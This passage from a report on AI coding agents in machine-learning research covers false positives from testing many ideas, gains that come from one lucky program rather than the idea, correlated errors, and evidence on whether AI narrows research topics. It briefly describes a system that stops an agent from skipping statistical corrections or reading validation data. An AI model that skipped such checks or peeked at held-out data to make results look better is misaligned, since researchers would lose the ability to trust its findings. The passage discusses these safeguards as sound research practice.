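Testing more ideas doesn't lower the share of positive results that are true if the extra ideas are equally good. If they are worse, three out of four positive results are false, but the group still finds twice as many real improvements as it did with ten ideas. Repeating the six or seven positive tests would leave about 1.3 true positives and 0.25 false ones, so about 84% of the remaining positives would be true.

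In the last row, a group tests ten times as many ideas with the same computing power. Each idea gets a tenth of the runs, so statistical power falls from 80% to about 20%, under the usual assumption that the noise follows a bell curve. The group finds half as many real improvements as it did with ten ideas and has far more false ones to sort out.

A 2% chance of working is plausible for a small change to a training program. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 changes, or 3%, and some of those probably only seemed to help because of luck. VentureBeat reports that his agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run. At a 2% chance, only two or three of them would test an idea that works.

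Retesting a result helps only if the new test would reveal what went wrong in the first. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a problem with testing each idea using a single program. They gave agents written descriptions of ways to improve a standard classifier on tables of data, such as filtering out some of the input columns, and had them write several independent programs for each idea. They then picked the idea with the best average score, took its highest-scoring program, and compared it on new data with twelve fresh programs for the same idea.

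| How the agent worked | Gain of the selected program | Average gain of fresh programs |
|---|---|---|
| Few calls and repairs allowed | 0.48 points | 0.10 points |
| Freer session | 0.80 points | 0.35 points |

The gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the original classifier. Most of the gain in the first row, and over half in the second, came from the particular program rather than the idea. The selected programs showed even larger gains, about 0.7 and 1.5 points, on the data used to choose them. A researcher who saw only those scores might spend the next month on an idea that improves accuracy by a tenth of a point.

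A few tasks produced most of this gap, and in the typical task it was only about 0.02 to 0.03 points. The averages for fresh programs also include failed attempts, which lower an idea's score considerably. The study covers four kinds of idea on small classification problems, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in language-model training. Still, the remedy of having an agent write five programs for the same idea takes little of a researcher's time.

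Another precaution is to raise the standard of evidence as the number of tests grows. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) proposes a system that does this, using the example of an AI agent that tries to improve a wine classifier. The system calculates a new threshold for each idea, and its software prevents the agent from skipping this step. It also ensures that the agent's code can't access the validation file while tuning the classifier.

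Corrections of this kind require a record of every test, including the failures. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that many of the agents' studies use a single random seed and don't estimate the variation between runs, and that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons an agent tried and dropped. People forget failed experiments too, but an agent can log all of them with almost no extra work, as the one in the CT project did.

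Large numbers of experiments can also share the same mistake. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models this by separating random error, which shrinks as studies accumulate, from a bias common to all studies that rely on the same AI, which does not shrink. Partly shared errors also limit how much additional experiments help. The average of 16 independent experiments has a quarter of the random error of one experiment. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average has half the error of one experiment, and no number of further experiments would bring it below about 45% of that error. In a machine-learning group, one agent could easily produce such a correlation, for example by preparing the data in the same slightly wrong way every time.

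The same study found that the share of papers reporting only significant results rose sharply in medicine and social science after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing suggests that language models make researchers less likely to publish null results, but other things changed in those years, and neither field works much like machine learning.

### Evidence on the choice of topics

There is a good deal of evidence on whether AI narrows what scientists study, but very little of it concerns machine-learning groups. The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026), analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified the ones that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower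 range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other.

One study found that AI use was concentrated in areas with a lot of data and had almost no connection with a topic's popularity or funding priority. This supports the worry that researchers choose topics where they can get quick scores, since new methods are easy to test where data is plentiful. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) similarly found that, in most fields, the share of papers in the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher for work that used AI than for other work.

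Both results compare AI papers with other papers, so they don't show that a whole field has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of those Hao and colleagues studied, and the rest could still have covered the remaining topics. The study also can't establish that AI caused the difference. Most of its AI papers used older methods such as image classifiers, and it deliberately excluded computer science.

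Making one step of research easier can also lead researchers to neglected topics. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories otherwise have to determine by slow experiments. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins with a known structure, but they saw no such change in early drug development. AlphaFold removed an obstacle that had kept people away from those proteins. A coding agent could similarly help researchers study machine-learning questions they had avoided because the code was tedious, but it can't supply missing computing power.

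The evidence closest to machine learning comes from *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much vocabulary overlapped among 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers have become steadily more alike since 2015, while physics and mathematics papers have not. This trend began long before large language models and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to researchers converging on deep learning and generative AI.

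Computer scientists were already converging on the same topics when experiments still took much of their time, so any effect of agents would have to show up as a change in that trend. The data end in 2025, before agents wrote most of the code in many groups. They also cover all of computer science, not just machine learning, and include only published papers, which omit most of what AI companies do.

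Agents might narrow research more if they also proposed the questions. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared human papers with 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, generated by five kinds of research agent, each running on five language models. Each agent started from five related papers and was asked for novel ideas. Within a research area, the agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. They were also closer to the starting papers than later human papers citing those same papers were. The pattern held in computer science, and GPT-5.4's ideas were less varied than those from any of the study's four open-weight models, which anyone can download.

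This result is better evidence of how agents behave than of how research groups do. A human paper may cite one of the five starting papers only in passing, so it isn't surprising that human papers range more widely. A researcher would also discard most of an agent's suggestions and add her own. But the result agrees with the weak-to-strong project, where agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas. A group that let agents fill its queue of experiments could run a record number of them and still explore a narrower range of ideas.

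*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economic models by Gans in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists choose more incremental projects, and only very capable AI leads them towards more novel ones. It is unclear whether coding agents are capable enough to have the second effect, and the answer may differ between kinds of research.

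AI companies could check whether their own researchers are studying more questions than in early 2025 or running more tests of the same ones. OpenAI already counts experiments per person and sorts agents' work by phase of research. To find out, it would also need to sort experiments by the question each was meant to answer.
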